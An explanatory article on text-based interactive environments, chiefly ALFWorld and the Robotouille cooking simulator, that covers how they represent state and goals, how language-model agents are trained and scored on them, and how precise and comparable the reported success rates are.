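# Text-based interactive environments for evaluating language-model agents: ALFWorld, Robotouille and what they measure about planning

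## What is a text-based interactive environment, and what does it ask of an agent?

A text-based interactive environment is a program that simulates a small world, such as a house or a kitchen. It prints a description of the surroundings, accepts a typed command, updates the simulated world, and prints a new description. An agent reads the descriptions and writes the commands. In most recent work, the agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

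Researchers use these environments to judge how well language models plan. A household errand takes several steps that depend on one another, and a simulated house is much cheaper to run than a robot in a real one. Two examples are ALFWorld, a set of household errands, and Robotouille, a cooking simulator in which some steps take time to finish.

These environments descend from typed-command adventure games, which became popular in the early 1980s with *Zork*. The game opens in a field beside a white house with a small mailbox. If the player types "open mailbox", the program reports that there is a leaflet inside. If the player then types "take leaflet", the program prints "Taken." The rest of the game works the same way. The *TextWorld* paper (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) uses this exchange as its opening example. TextWorld is a software library that generates new games of this type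 and can also run many of the old ones. It was built as a testing ground for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

In *Zork* the player can type anything, but the program recognises only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and only some of those do anything at a given moment. A valid action is a command that the environment would accept and carry out in its current state. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) puts the chance that a random ten-token command is valid at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ (a token is a word or a piece of one). The paper's reinforcement-learning agent, which had to build commands token by token, made no real progress. Some other games and some agent benchmarks provide a list of commands to choose from, which makes the task a different one.

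### One exchange and its parts

Shridhar and colleagues illustrate the inside of such a program with a player who stands in front of a closed microwave that contains a mug. The program holds this situation as a handful of facts:

```
closed(microwave)    openable(microwave)
in(mug, microwave)   at(player, microwave)
```

The state is the complete set of facts. Each fact consists of a predicate, which is a property or relation such as "closed" or "in", and the objects it applies to. The agent receives only an observation, which the program builds from a template, for example "You arrive at microwave 1. The microwave 1 is closed." The observation leaves out the mug because the closed door hides it.

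Suppose the agent now types "open microwave 1". This action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can take effect. The player must be at the microwave, and the microwave must be openable and currently closed. All of this is true, so the program removes closed(microwave) from the state and adds open(microwave). Transition rules determine how each action changes the state. The program then prints a second observation, which reports that the microwave is open and has a mug inside. If the agent had typed the same command from the other side of the kitchen, the state would not have changed and ALFWorld would have printed "Nothing happens".

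An episode (one attempt at one task) also has a goal and a step limit. The agent reads the goal as a sentence, such as "put a hot mug in the cabinet", while the program stores it as facts that must be true at the end. An episode fails if the agent hasn't finished the task within the step limit, which Shridhar and colleagues set at 50 actions for training. The step limit differs from the task's horizon, which is the number of actions in the best plan. With a limit of 50, an agent can run out of steps on a task with a horizon of six if it uses the first 45 to open the wrong drawers.

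### Markov decision processes and partial observability

The standard mathematical description of such a world is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s
- a reward function R
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives

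The agent's task is to choose actions that maximize the expected sum of γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t. "Markov" means that the transition function depends only on the current state and the action, not on earlier history. For example, a closed microwave opens the same way whether the agent just shut it or found it closed.

Games generated by TextWorld are a simple case. Their transitions are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Some adventure games involve luck, and Côté and colleagues mention a climb that succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise drops the player into the previous room. By default, TextWorld games reward the agent only for reaching the goal, so it can't tell from its score whether it is getting closer.

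If the agent could read the whole state, it would only need to search for a path from the first state to one where the goal holds. Under partial observability, the agent sees only part of the state. The formal description then also includes a set of possible observations and a function that selects which part of the state to print after each command. This makes the environment a partially observable Markov decision process.

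The agent needs a memory because the text it reads doesn't show the full state of the environment. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest, where the sensible next move depends on whether the agent has already come across a blue key, even though the text in front of it is the same either way. The Markov property therefore holds for the state but not for what the agent reads. A language-model agent usually has the whole transcript so far in its prompt, which serves as its memory.

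The agent also has to explore. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu et al., 2025) contrasts a robot that knows the layout of a house and the location of the object it has to fetch with a robot that starts in an unfamiliar house with obstructed views. The first robot can write out a complete plan before it moves, but the second can't, however well it reasons, because the plan depends on facts it doesn't have yet. In ALFWorld, an apple in a drawer appears in the text only after the agent opens the drawer, so a good plan includes some actions whose only purpose is to find something out.

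### PDDL and automatic scoring

Many of these environments define their rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee wrote it for a 1998 competition between planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, so that all the planners could run on the same problems in the same notation. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, say its purpose is to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what the actions do. They deliberately left out advice about which actions are useful for which goal.

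*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two parts of a PDDL description. The domain file defines the predicates and actions. The problem file lists the objects in one scene, the initial state and the goal. One domain file for kitchens can serve any number of problem files.

Here is a simplified action for opening things like microwaves:

```
(:action open-receptacle
  :parameters   (?r - receptacle)
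  :precondition (and (at player ?r) (openable ?r) (closed ?r))
  :effect       (and (open ?r) (not (closed ?r))))
```

The variable ?r stands for any receptacle (ALFWorld's word for anything that can hold an object). The precondition line requires the player to be at the receptacle, and the receptacle to be openable and closed. The effect line makes the receptacle open and no longer closed. Facts that the effect line leaves out stay the same, so the mug is still in the microwave afterwards.

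A planner that reads both files starts with every fact and every rule. An agent in a text environment has a harder start in the same kitchen. It gets sentences, and has to work out the rules from the model's existing assumptions about microwaves (its prior) and from the results of its actions.

Such a description makes scoring easy, because the program always has both the complete state and the goal as lists of facts. After each action it checks whether every goal fact is in the state, and if so, the episode is a success. No human or second model has to grade the transcript. With a written plan for making tea, the marker has to decide whether it matters that the plan never mentions opening the cupboard, whereas in a text environment an agent that forgets to open the cupboard doesn't get the cup.

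The same representation is useful for more than the final check:

- The program can find every valid action by testing each action's preconditions against the current state. Côté and colleagues work through a kitchen with an open fridge and an apple inside, where the valid actions are to close the fridge and to take the apple.
- A validator can test a written plan before anyone executes it. The one that Zhan and colleagues use reports undefined objects, unmet preconditions and goals that the plan would leave unsatisfied.
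- A generator can guarantee that a game has a solution by building it backwards. For a game about eating an apple, TextWorld can start with the apple in the player's hands, put it back in the fridge, close the fridge, and make that the opening state.

TextWorld uses templates to generate a game's text separately from its logic. The same game can have a "dusty bench" in a "steam room" or, with plainer templates, an object named only "stand" and a number. The states, actions and goal are identical in both versions, but the second gives a language model much less information. ALFWorld's rules are written in PDDL, and the TextWorld engine runs them as a game.

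The automatic check covers only the facts for which someone wrote a predicate. If the goal doesn't mention the fridge door, an agent that leaves it open still gets a full score. A plan can also pass every symbolic test and still fail in a more detailed environment. Zhan and colleagues designed their system around this problem, and give the example of an object that the agent finds it can't grasp only when it tries to pick it up.

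### Open-loop and closed-loop agents

An open-loop agent writes its whole plan at the start and never sees the results, while a closed-loop agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one.

Under partial observability, an open-loop agent has to guess which drawer the apple is in. Shridhar and colleagues tested something close to this in the visual simulator that ALFWorld mirrors. They trained one version of their agent to act with no visual or textual feedback, and it solved 0% of the held-out tasks. The version with feedback solved 18.8% in familiar rooms and 10.1% in new ones. These were small networks from 2020, and even the one with feedback failed most tasks, but one should expect 0% from any agent that can't find out where things are.

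People hardly ever act open-loop either. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) describes a traveller going from Trento to Canberra who books the flights in advance, leaves lunch at Milan airport undecided, and has to revise the plan when a problem in Hong Kong makes the last connection impossible. Agents can also combine planning ahead with reacting to what happens. The system that Gong and colleagues built plans several actions at a time, runs them, and revises its description of the world when one fails.

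The best-known closed-loop format for language models comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. The model alternates written reasoning with actions, and the environment supplies the observations:

```
Thought: I need a mug. There may be one in the microwave, so I'll check there.
Action: open microwave 1
Observation: You open the microwave 1. In it, you see a mug 1.
```

The thought doesn't change the simulated kitchen. It only adds text to the transcript, which the model reads before it writes its next line. In their ALFWorld prompts, Yao and colleagues used thoughts sparingly, to do things like split the goal into subgoals or guess where an object might be, and let the model decide when to write one.

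Another agent ran without the thoughts. It was still closed-loop, because it saw every observation, but it tended to break the goal down wrongly or lose track of the state of the environment. So an agent can have feedback without much explicit reasoning.

### What counts as planning

In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso define planning as choosing and organising the actions that can achieve a given objective. In their 2014 paper, they add that this requires being able to predict the effects of actions in various states.

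In an example from the PDDL manual, you have a briefcase at home with your paycheck in it and a dictionary next to it. You want the briefcase and the dictionary at the office, and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves everything inside it, so someone who plans ahead takes the paycheck out and puts the dictionary in before going to work.

This definition excludes two other ways to get things done. One is recalling a familiar routine. The textbook points out that a vending machine or a driverless train works on its own without deliberating, because its designer did the deliberating. Similarly, a language model trained on thousands of descriptions of people heating food may produce the right steps in the right order because the writers had already worked them out.

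An agent can also react step by step. The textbook's example is a bird that moves its eyes, head and body to keep a target in view, which is purposeful but doesn't require thinking about consequences. A bird that drops stones into a pitcher until the water lifts a worm within reach does need to think about them. A closed-loop agent might think several actions ahead at every step, or it might do whatever the last observation suggests.

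These agents are hard for a benchmark to distinguish because they can all produce the same commands. A planner, an agent reciting a routine and a reactive agent might all go to the microwave, open it and heat the mug. Their behavior differs when the routine is wrong, as in the briefcase example, where an agent that picks up the briefcase and leaves as usual takes the paycheck to the office. Even then, a reactive agent can notice the mistake on arrival, go home and fix it, and the final check will find every goal fact in place. Its lack of foresight adds a few steps, which affects the score only if the step limit is tight or the agent can't undo the mistake.

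## How does ALFWorld work, and what do its scores record?

ALFWorld takes its tasks from ALFRED, a 2020 dataset in which an agent does household chores in a simulated 3D house. An ALFRED agent sees the room through a camera and acts through small physical movements, such as moving ahead, turning left or picking something up. Shridhar and colleagues rebuilt each scene as a TextWorld game with the same furniture, objects and goal. The game engine uses a planning program called Fast Downward to keep the PDDL state up to date, and a text generator turns that state into sentences. Because every game has both a text and a visual version, an agent can practise in text before trying the visual version, where the original agent did worse.

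The text games leave out ALFRED's chores that involve slicing food or carrying things in a bowl. They also omit the step-by-step instructions that people wrote for ALFRED's tasks, so the agent gets only the goal and has to work out the steps.

### Rooms and task types

ALFWorld has 120 rooms: 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms. The goals come from templates, two for each of the six task types, so their wording is a little odd.

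| Task type | Example of a goal | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put a pencil in drawer | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | look at book under the desklamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | put a hot mug in cabinet | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | put a cool bottle in countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
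| Pick Two & Place | find two remotecontrol and put them in armchair | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The seen games take place in rooms from the training set, but with the objects in different places and quantities. The unseen games take place in new rooms with different furniture and layouts. Most published scores are for the 134 unseen games, though some papers use both sets or a sample of 128 games.

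### Commands and a complete episode

An agent has eleven commands. It can go to a place, take or put an object, open or close a receptacle, switch on a lamp ("use desklamp 1"), examine something, and check what it is carrying. It can also heat, cool or clean an object, each with a single command. The command "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" heats the mug without the agent opening the microwave door, setting a time or waiting. Going somewhere also takes one command, however far away it is.

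In an example episode built from the game's templates, the opening text lists the kitchen furniture and gives the goal, "put a hot mug in cabinet".

| Command | Reply | Change in the state |
|---|---|---|
| go to countertop 1 | You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see a knife 1, and a mug 1. | The player is at the countertop |
| take mug 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the mug 1 from the countertop 1. | The player holds the mug |
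| heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | Nothing happens. | None |
| go to microwave 1 | You arrive at microwave 1. The microwave 1 is closed. | The player is at the microwave |
| heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | You heat the mug 1 with the microwave 1. | The mug is hot |
| go to cabinet 1 | You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is closed. | The player is at the cabinet |
| open cabinet 1 | You open the cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is empty. | The cabinet is open |
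| put mug 1 in/on cabinet 1 | You won! | The mug is in the cabinet, so every goal fact holds |

The agent used eight commands but needed only seven. Its first attempt to heat the mug failed because the agent was still at the countertop, but the reply didn't include this reason. ALFWorld gives the same reply to any command that fails or changes nothing, including a misspelled object name, an attempt to put something in a closed cabinet, or opening a drawer that is already open.

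This mug was in plain view at the first stop, but the search usually takes longer. One example game from Shridhar and colleagues has a living room with 21 drawers. Checking them all would take two commands per drawer (go to it, open it), so an agent would use 42 of its 50 steps before moving any object. Agents finish much sooner when they have learned where objects tend to be. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a trained agent needed 14.7 steps on average in the unseen games it solved. It averaged 10.6 steps on Clean & Place and 21.8 on Pick Two & Place, which requires two searches and two deliveries.

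### How precise is a success rate?

The success rate is the share of episodes that end in success, and it depends partly on which games happen to be in the test set. If an agent's true success rate is p and it plays n independent games, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a measured success rate of 90% on 134 games, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 134) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 95%. An agent that solves 121 games and one that solves 125 may well be equally good.

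The scores for single task types are much less precise. Pick Two & Place has only 17 unseen games, so each game is worth almost six points, and at 82% the standard error is about nine points. The standard error formula also fails for a perfect score, where it gives zero. A common rule is that with no failures in n games, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/n, which is 2.2% for all 134 unseen games.

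Some comparisons use far fewer games. Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, report success rates of 83% for their method and 67% for ReAct on 12 games. The gap is two games, and each rate has a standard error of more than ten points. Two of their method's ten successes came on a second attempt. They started with 14 games but dropped two because ALFWorld didn't register the success after the agents had finished the task, so its automatic check is not always right.

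When two agents play the same games, counting the games that only one of them solved is more informative. Raw counts at least show how small a gap is. In *AttnSR* (2026), two training methods score 97.0% and 94.8% on the unseen games, or 130 games against 127. *EVOKE* (2026) estimates its intervals by resampling the games with replacement 10,000 times and recomputing the score each time.

### The original agent and ReAct

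Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent, BUTLER, to imitate a rule-based expert because reinforcement learning had made no progress. The expert is a hand-written program that splits each task into subgoals and works through them in order. During training, BUTLER chose some of the actions itself while the expert supplied the right action for every situation BUTLER reached, so its training included examples of recovering from its own mistakes.

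BUTLER solved 40% of the seen text games and 37% of the unseen ones, in good part because of a retry rule. When a command failed, the program tried up to five alternatives until one worked. Without the rule, the agent got stuck repeating the same failed command and solved only 19% and 22%.

ReAct involved no training on the games. Before each test game, Yao and colleagues showed PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, two solved games of the same task type. They had written out three solved games per task type, with short thoughts added. Two of the three can be chosen and ordered in six ways, giving six possible prompts, and they tested all six on the 134 unseen games.

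Of the six prompts, the best scored 71%, the worst 48%, and the average was 57%. With the thoughts removed from the same examples, the best score was 45%. Including the thoughts raised the score for all six prompts, by 33% to 90% in relative terms. Since the prompts were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the written reasoning helped PaLM-540B.

The 71% is harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues identified the best prompt from the test scores. Suppose all six prompts had a true success rate of 57%. The standard error would be 4.3 points, and the best of six independent scores would be around 62% by chance. The actual best score is well above that, so some prompts probably worked better than others. But someone who writes one prompt without seeing the test results should expect a score closer to 57%. Yao and colleagues report all three figures, whereas Dutta and Hsiao give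 only 70.9% as ReAct's score.

The breakdown by task type has the same problem to a greater degree. The "best of 6" row gives the highest score for each type, and different prompts were best for different types. Weighting those six scores by the number of games gives about 75%, which is higher than any single prompt achieved. BUTLER's scores also come from the best of eight runs, but Shridhar and colleagues chose the run by its training score, which doesn't inflate the test score in the same way.

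Nobody outside Google can repeat the PaLM experiment, because the company never released the model. Yao and colleagues also got 78% with a version of GPT-3, but Dutta and Hsiao point out that OpenAI shut that version down in January 2024.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The next gains came from training small open models on ALFWorld itself. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports success rates of 70% to 90% for 7-billion-parameter (7B) models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on expert games. The rule-based expert that comes with the benchmark solves 90.3% of the unseen games.

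Reinforcement learning, which had failed for the 2020 agent, also became practical, because modern language models already solve some games without it and training can build on those successes. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, solves about 15% of the games with a plain prompt.

The best-known method is GiGPO, from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. It builds on an earlier method called GRPO, which has the model play the same game several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt τ gets a reward R(τ), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and its advantage is

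A(τ) = (R(τ) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model plays the mug game eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the actions from the successful attempts more likely and those from the failed attempts less likely. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, so if the agent opened four useless drawers on its way to a success, training rewards it for opening them.

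GiGPO keeps this comparison and adds one between single steps. Attempts at the same game often pass through the same state, partly because agents wander in loops and repeat actions that do nothing. The training program groups the actions that the model took from each repeated state. It scores each action by its discounted return, which is the reward that followed, multiplied by the discount factor γ for each step in between. Then it compares the scores within each group.

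Say that in three attempts the agent stands at the countertop with the mug in its hand:

- In one attempt it goes to the microwave and succeeds three steps later. With γ = 0.95, the score for going to the microwave is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86.
- In another it goes to the fridge first and succeeds ten steps later, which gives 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.
- In the last it goes to the sofa and never finishes, so the score is 0.

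Going to the microwave is 0.37 above the average of 0.49, going to the fridge is 0.11 above it, and going to the sofa is 0.49 below it. GRPO would have given the microwave and the fridge the same credit, because both attempts succeeded. GiGPO doesn't need any extra games for this, since it only sorts the attempts the model has already played.

The 7B model reached 90.8% with GiGPO, compared with 77.6% with GRPO. The 1.5B model reached 86.7% with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.5% from an independent rerun of the 1.5B model. Chen and Chen tested the released models on the unseen games and got 91.8% for the 7B model but 79.1% for the 1.5B model.

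Feng and colleagues report the 7B score as 90.8 ± 1.3, where 1.3 is the standard deviation over three training runs. The standard deviation reflects randomness in training but not the uncertainty from the small number of test games, because the test games are the same for every run.

Several methods from 2026 score higher still. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.3% for the same 7B model, and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 96.1%. The trained agent in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* solved 131 of the 134 unseen games (97.8%), and its three failures were all in Pick Two & Place. A new method could solve at most three more games than that, which leaves very little improvement to measure.

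### General-purpose models in 2026

Models that haven't been trained on ALFWorld score lower, and their scores vary much more. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Luna solved 55.2% of 134 games when it chose each action itself. It solved 94% of the Examine in Light games and 88% of Pick & Place, but only 39% of the cleaning games, 30% of the heating games and 19% of the cooling games.

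*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports a more extreme version of this pattern. The open model Gemma-4-26B with ReAct solved 96% of the Pick & Place games on its first attempt and none of the cleaning, heating, cooling or lamp games. A model that can find an apple and put it on a table should be able to plan a stop at the microwave in between. I suspect that an agent like this fails the heating games because it hasn't discovered that the game has a heating command, or how to word it, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

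The same family of models does far better with help. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna a set of rules that a language model had extracted from recorded training games, along with a program that checked each proposed action against those rules. The agent solved 132 of the 134 unseen games in one attempt each. With WALL-E, an older method that also checks actions against learned rules, the same model solved 129. So the gap between 55% and 98% comes mostly from the setup around the model, including the information it is given about the game beforehand.

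*HarnessX* (2026) is about the harness, the software that connects a model to its environment through prompts, tools, memory and control rules. With a fixed harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.6% on 134 games and GPT-5.4 scored 76.9%. A second AI system then rewrote the harness over several rounds, and Sonnet's score rose to 94.8% and GPT-5.4's to 97.8%.

The scoring behind these figures is more lenient than it looks. A game counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a score of 83.6% would correspond to about 60% for a single attempt. Attempts at the same game tend to succeed or fail together, so the real single-attempt rate is probably between 60% and 83.6%. The final scores also come from each model's best round, and the system improved the harness on the same 134 games used for scoring. *Self-Improving Agents* avoids some of this ambiguity by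 reporting that its own method with Gemma solved 65.7% of the games on the first attempt and 84.3% within five.

No one appears to have published a score on the 134 unseen games for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest test is in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only 15 of its 157 planning tasks are from ALFWorld, and the models play them by writing Python code. With 15 games, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

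### Why scores from different prompts are not comparable

Two agents can play the same 134 games under different conditions, and the most important difference is whether the prompt lists every valid action at each step. The ReAct prompts have no such list, so the model has to learn the wording of the commands from its two examples. Chen and Chen report that the prompt Feng and colleagues used for GiGPO does include one. An agent with the list can avoid misspelling a command by copying it, and it doesn't have to discover that heating is possible. The list can also reveal where an object is, since "take mug 1 from countertop 1" appears only when the mug is there. The 20-point rise from ReAct's 71% to GiGPO's 91% therefore doesn't measure better planning alone.

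Scores also depend on the step limit. *LifeMem* (2026) allows only 20 steps per game instead of 50. The trained agent that solved 131 games averaged more than 20 steps in its successful Pick Two & Place games, so it would have failed many of them under the lower limit.

GPT-4o's reported scores differ widely, which shows how much these conditions can matter. Feng and colleagues list it at 48.0%, a number that later papers copy. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), GPT-4o with ReAct solves 80.6% of 134 games. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses the lower figure to argue that its trained 1.5B model, at 91.4%, substantially outperforms GPT-4o. The lead would be 11 points instead of 43 if it used the higher figure. The 1.5B model was also trained on ALFWorld's own games, while GPT-4o was only prompted.

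## How does Robotouille work, and what do time delays add?

Robotouille is a cooking simulator from Cornell University in which some processes take time. A patty needs several steps on the stove, and the robot can cut lettuce in the meantime. Ordering the work so that other steps happen while a delayed process runs is called asynchronous planning. In ALFWorld, nothing takes time. The command "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" makes a mug hot in one step, so the agent never has to decide what to do while something heats.

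Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues presented the *Robotouille* simulator at ICLR 2025. GPT-4o solved 47% of the tasks without delays and 11% of those with delays. The two sets of tasks also differ in length and ingredients, so the delays account for only part of the gap.

### The kitchen and its files

The agent controls a robot in a kitchen with stations (tables, cutting boards, stoves, fryers and sinks) and items such as bread, patties and pots. Every command takes one step, whether the robot walks to another station, picks something up, stacks one item on another, makes a single cut or does nothing. After each step the agent reads a description of the whole kitchen and a list of valid actions. No item is behind a closed door, so the agent doesn't have to search for anything.

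Robotouille defines each kitchen with a domain file and a problem file, as in PDDL, but the files are in JSON. Each predicate comes with a sentence template, such as "{0} is directly on top of {1}", which the program fills in to write the observations.

The PDDL action for opening a microwave changed its facts immediately. Robotouille keeps these immediate effects and adds "special effects", which are pieces of code that can depend on a condition or act later. In simplified form, cooking a patty works like this:

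```
cook patty1 on stove1
    now:            iscooking(patty1)
    3 steps later:  iscooked(patty1), no longer iscooking(patty1)
```

The patty counts as cooking only while it is on the stove. The problem file sets the delay. In the example file that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues print, a patty takes three steps to cook and a lettuce takes three cuts.

To describe this mathematically, they split the state into two parts, the facts ŝ and a set of timers H. An action at step i that starts a delay of d steps creates the timer

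h(x) = d − (x − i)

where x is the current step. If the robot starts a patty at step 1 with d = 3, the timer is at 3 then and reaches 0 at step 4. The program then adds the fact that the patty is cooked and deletes the timer. The timers keep the process Markov. With the facts alone, the next state would depend on how long ago the patty went on the stove. The definition calls only the facts observable, so an agent can read that a patty is cooking but not how many steps remain.

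### Goals and shuffled kitchens

A request like "make lettuce cheese sandwich on table" leaves a lot open. It doesn't specify which table to use, which slice of bread goes at the bottom, or whether the lettuce goes above the cheese. The goal in the problem file therefore lists conditions that any acceptable sandwich meets:

- One slice of bread is directly on a table.
- Another slice is at the same table with nothing on top of it.
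- The lettuce and the cheese are at that table.

With two slices of bread and three tables, 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 finished sandwiches meet these conditions, and the program accepts all of them. A sandwich with tomato added would also meet the conditions, since none of them forbids extra ingredients.

A generator then produces variants of each kitchen. It shuffles the existing objects and adds new ones, which changes both the description and the shortest route to the goal. The original problem file contains everything the recipe needs, so every variant does too.

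Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built three datasets this way, each with ten tasks and ten kitchens per task:

- **Synchronous.** The robot assembles sandwiches and burgers, and has to cut some of the ingredients. Anything that needs cooking is already cooked, so there are no delays.
- **Asynchronous.** The meat starts raw, and some recipes add fries, onion rings or soup. For soup, the robot fills a pot at the sink, boils the water, adds the ingredients and serves the soup in a bowl. Filling and boiling both take time.
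- **Multi-agent.** Two to four robots share a kitchen. In one task they make two different soups, and an ingredient can't come out of a pot once it is in, so the robots have to agree beforehand which ingredient goes where. One model can control the robots in turns or all of them at once.

They published no scores for the multi-agent set and left it for future work.

A Robotouille episode succeeds if the agent reaches the goal within 1.5 times the optimal number of steps for that particular kitchen. The agent gets about 15 steps for a 10-step sandwich and 123 for the longest task, which needs 82. ALFWorld instead sets a fixed limit of 50 steps, which is generous for short tasks but tight for long ones.

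### A worked schedule

Suppose the robot is standing at a stove with a raw patty on it. A lettuce is on the cutting board, the bottom bun is on one table and the top bun is on another. The patty takes three steps to cook and the lettuce takes three cuts. Delivering an item takes three steps (pick up, move, stack). In this kind of burger only the buns have a fixed place, so the lettuce can go under the patty. Here are three ways to make it:

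| Cut while the patty cooks | Wait by the stove | Cut first, cook afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1: start the patty | 1: start the patty | 1: move to the board |
| 2: move to the board | 2–4: do nothing | 2–4: cut the lettuce |
| 3–5: cut the lettuce | 5–7: deliver the patty | 5–7: deliver the lettuce |
| 6–8: deliver the lettuce | 8: move to the board | 8: move to the stove |
| 9: move to the stove | 9–11: cut the lettuce | 9: start the patty |
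| 10–12: deliver the patty | 12–14: deliver the lettuce | 10–12: do nothing |
| 13–16: fetch the top bun | 15–18: fetch the top bun | 13–19: deliver the patty, fetch the top bun |
| **16 steps** | **18 steps** | **19 steps** |

Cutting during the delay avoids three steps of waiting but adds one walk back to the stove, so it saves two steps. Cooking last is the slowest plan because little is left to do during the delay.

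The best plan takes 16 steps, so the limit for this kitchen is 1.5 times that, or 24, and all three plans pass. An agent that waits by the stove would still pass with a longer cooking time. If the patty takes d steps to cook, that agent needs 15 + d steps, while the best plan needs 16 or d + 8, whichever is larger. The ratio between them is highest at d = 8, where it is 23/16 ≈ 1.44, still under 1.5. In a kitchen with one delay, an agent that never overlaps its work can therefore succeed if it makes few other mistakes. Recipes with several delays leave less room for waiting because the wasted steps add up. The number of steps in successful episodes measures asynchronous planning more directly than the success rate does.

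### How delays enlarge the search

A planning program that looks for the best schedule has more states to consider when there are delays. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues put the cost of a search without delays at O(|S| + |A|), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With n timers that each run for d steps, it becomes

O(|S| × (d + 1)ⁿ + |A|)

Each timer can have 0 to d steps left, so it has d + 1 possible values. With d = 3 and two timers (n = 2), such as a patty on the stove and a potato in the fryer, every arrangement of the kitchen has 4² = 16 versions. A third timer would raise this to 64.

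This count is an upper bound. A single robot can't start two processes in the same step, so two timers of equal length never show the same number while both are running, which rules out three of the 16 combinations. The count also applies to a program that searches through states, which a language model doesn't do explicitly. It gives a reason to expect delays to be hard, but we can't use it to predict how much a model's success rate will fall.

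### The 2025 results

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each model one solved example and tested it in three ways. In the simplest, the model wrote the whole plan at once. In the second, it did the same but estimated the resulting state before each action. The third was a version of ReAct in which the model saw the new state after every action but kept only its latest reasoning and action in memory. They chose this version after a trial on nine problems, in which it solved three, as many as any other version and at a lower cost.

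| | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole plan at once | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, whole plan with estimated states | 14% | 1% |
| GPT-4o with ReAct | 47% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini with ReAct | 11% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku with ReAct | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with ReAct | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash failed with ReAct because it tried to reach the goal of the solved example instead of the goal of its assigned task.

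Low open-loop scores mean something different in Robotouille than in ALFWorld, where an agent without feedback can't know which drawer holds the apple. A Robotouille agent gets the full layout at the start, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a good enough planner could write a perfect plan without feedback. But one wrong step can ruin a long plan. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, a 30-step plan has only a 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% chance of being entirely right. ReAct gives the model a chance to notice a mistake and adjust.

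Each set has 100 episodes, and each task has ten. The table shows how many GPT-4o with ReAct solved.

| Synchronous task | Horizon | Solved | Asynchronous task | Horizon | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese sandwich | 10 | 7 | Cheese chicken sandwich | 21 | 2 |
| Lettuce sandwich | 14 | 8 | Lettuce chicken sandwich | 27 | 3 |
| Lettuce tomato sandwich | 24 | 8 | Fried chicken sandwich with lettuce and tomato | 37 | 4 |
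| Hamburger | 10 | 4 | Tomato burger, fries | 42 | 1 |
| Cheeseburger | 15 | 6 | Onion cheeseburger, onion rings | 46 | 0 |
| Double cheeseburger | 23 | 2 | Potato soup | 19 | 1 |
| Lettuce tomato cheeseburger | 36 | 5 | Onion soup | 42 | 0 |
| Two lettuce chicken sandwiches | 44 | 3 | Tomato soup, chicken sandwich | 46 | 0 |
| Two lettuce tomato burgers | 63 | 2 | Tomato onion soup, two chicken sandwiches | 68 | 0 |
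| Burger, chicken sandwich | 57 | 2 | Potato onion soup, burger, chicken sandwich | 82 | 0 |
| Average or total | 29.6 | 47 | Average or total | 43.0 | 11 |

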